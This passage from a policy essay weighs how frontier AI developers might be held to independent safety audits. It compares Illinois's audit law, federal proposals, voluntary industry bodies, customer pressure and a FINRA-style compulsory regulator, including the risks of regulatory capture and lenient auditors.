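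The Illinois law fills several of the gaps that Mondaq identified in the White House Accord's audit commitment. It would also apply to Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the Accord, if they train a large enough model. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would not need an audit, which partly answers the objection that fixed costs fall hardest on small developers. But a small developer with a dangerous model would also escape the audit.

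An audit law reduces the advantage of staying out of a voluntary body. If the Council required an annual audit and the law did not, a developer could avoid the whole cost of the audit by staying out. Once the law requires a similar audit of every large developer, an outsider avoids only the cost of the Council's additional rules.

The Illinois audit has two weaknesses. It checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, but the developer still chooses the thresholds in that framework, as under the Seoul commitments. The penalties are also small for the largest firms. The Senate's version caps them at $1 million for a first violation, or 0.005% of revenue for a firm with $20 billion in revenue, and $3 million for each later one.

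Voluntary bodies could still influence what the law requires in practice. The Senate's version requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If the FMF announces an industry consensus on biological tests, a developer outside it may have to explain to Illinois how it deals with those tests. By loosely claiming to speak for the field, the FMF could then create legal consequences for firms it never consulted.

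Other legislatures are considering audits. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee independent organisations that audit large frontier developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. The Senate version of the Illinois bill would let a developer comply by following an equivalent or stricter federal law, so a developer might not need a second audit if federal law also required one.

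### What customers can demand

Customers can put pressure on a developer without waiting for legislation. A hospital group could refuse to buy any model that lacked an independent audit, whether or not its developer belonged to SAFA. Film ratings have long relied on similar pressure. No American law requires films to be rated, but many cinemas have been reluctant to show unrated ones.

There is little evidence that AI customers do this yet. The software vendor Airia (2026) predicts that the Illinois requirements will spread through contracts and procurement, as businesses ask their suppliers for the same documents. This is plausible, but Airia has a commercial interest in the prediction because it sells to businesses that would need help with those documents.

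Customer pressure would also miss some of the firms that matter most for safety. A bank can require an audit in its contract with OpenAI, but a person who downloads a free open-weight model may have no contract to negotiate. And customers mainly want a model that is safe for them, whereas the most serious dangers fall on other people. A company could be satisfied with a model that never leaks its data, even if a criminal could use the same model to attack a power station.

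A voluntary body that tried to organise customers would face legal limits. *Governing AI Without Agencies* lists market access among the ways a self-regulator can impose meaningful sanctions, but identifies antitrust law as the central constraint on private governance. A hospital that decides alone to buy only audited models is making an ordinary purchasing decision. But if SAFA's founders agreed to supply cloud services only to SAFA members, an excluded developer could reasonably call that agreement a boycott.

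### What compulsion costs

The case for compulsory membership is that it would solve problems voluntary bodies cannot. It would end free riding and adverse selection, and no member would lose American customers to an outsider during a 30-day review. If a model's failure can kill strangers, it is also hard to justify letting its developer choose whether any common rule applies.

A body that can keep a company out of the market has a power that people normally expect a government to control. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that FINRA can investigate, judge and fine its members, and that expelling a broker may in effect exclude it from the industry. The institute expects an AI equivalent to have comparable power if the law made membership or certification a condition of releasing a model. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed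 the decision. An AI developer facing expulsion would probably ask for the same protection.

Government control can change how a private body works. According to the Cato Institute, the SEC at first stayed in the background, ready to intervene, but increasingly determined FINRA's rules and reviewed its decisions. The institute accepts that some of this was justified. One of Hassabis's main reasons for wanting a private body was that it could revise its tests every quarter, which becomes harder the more an agency has to approve. An agency could let urgent changes take effect at once and review them later, but a developer might then lose months to a badly designed test.

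Capture, in which firms come to control their regulator, would also be a greater danger in AI than in finance. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, the Washington Examiner notes, while an AI body might begin with a handful. The article argues that members should therefore not decide which companies the rules cover, and that federal review must be more than a formality. A compulsory SAFA controlled by its founders would be worse for Meta than a voluntary one, because Meta could not opt out of a rule that favoured its rivals.

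Members of a compulsory body also cannot protest by leaving. When Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI, outsiders learned that something might be wrong with the partnership. A broker that thinks FINRA's rules are foolish can complain but has to remain a member. A compulsory AI body that included all ten developers therefore could not cite its full membership as evidence that they agreed with its tests.

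Legislators could instead make the audit compulsory and leave membership voluntary, as Illinois has done. Under the federal discussion draft, developers would hire licensed auditors, so no single private body would control access to the market. Competition among auditors would give developers some protection against an unfair one, but it would also let them look for a lenient one. The licensing agency would have to identify and remove lenient auditors, so it would need staff who understand the tests as well as the developers do.
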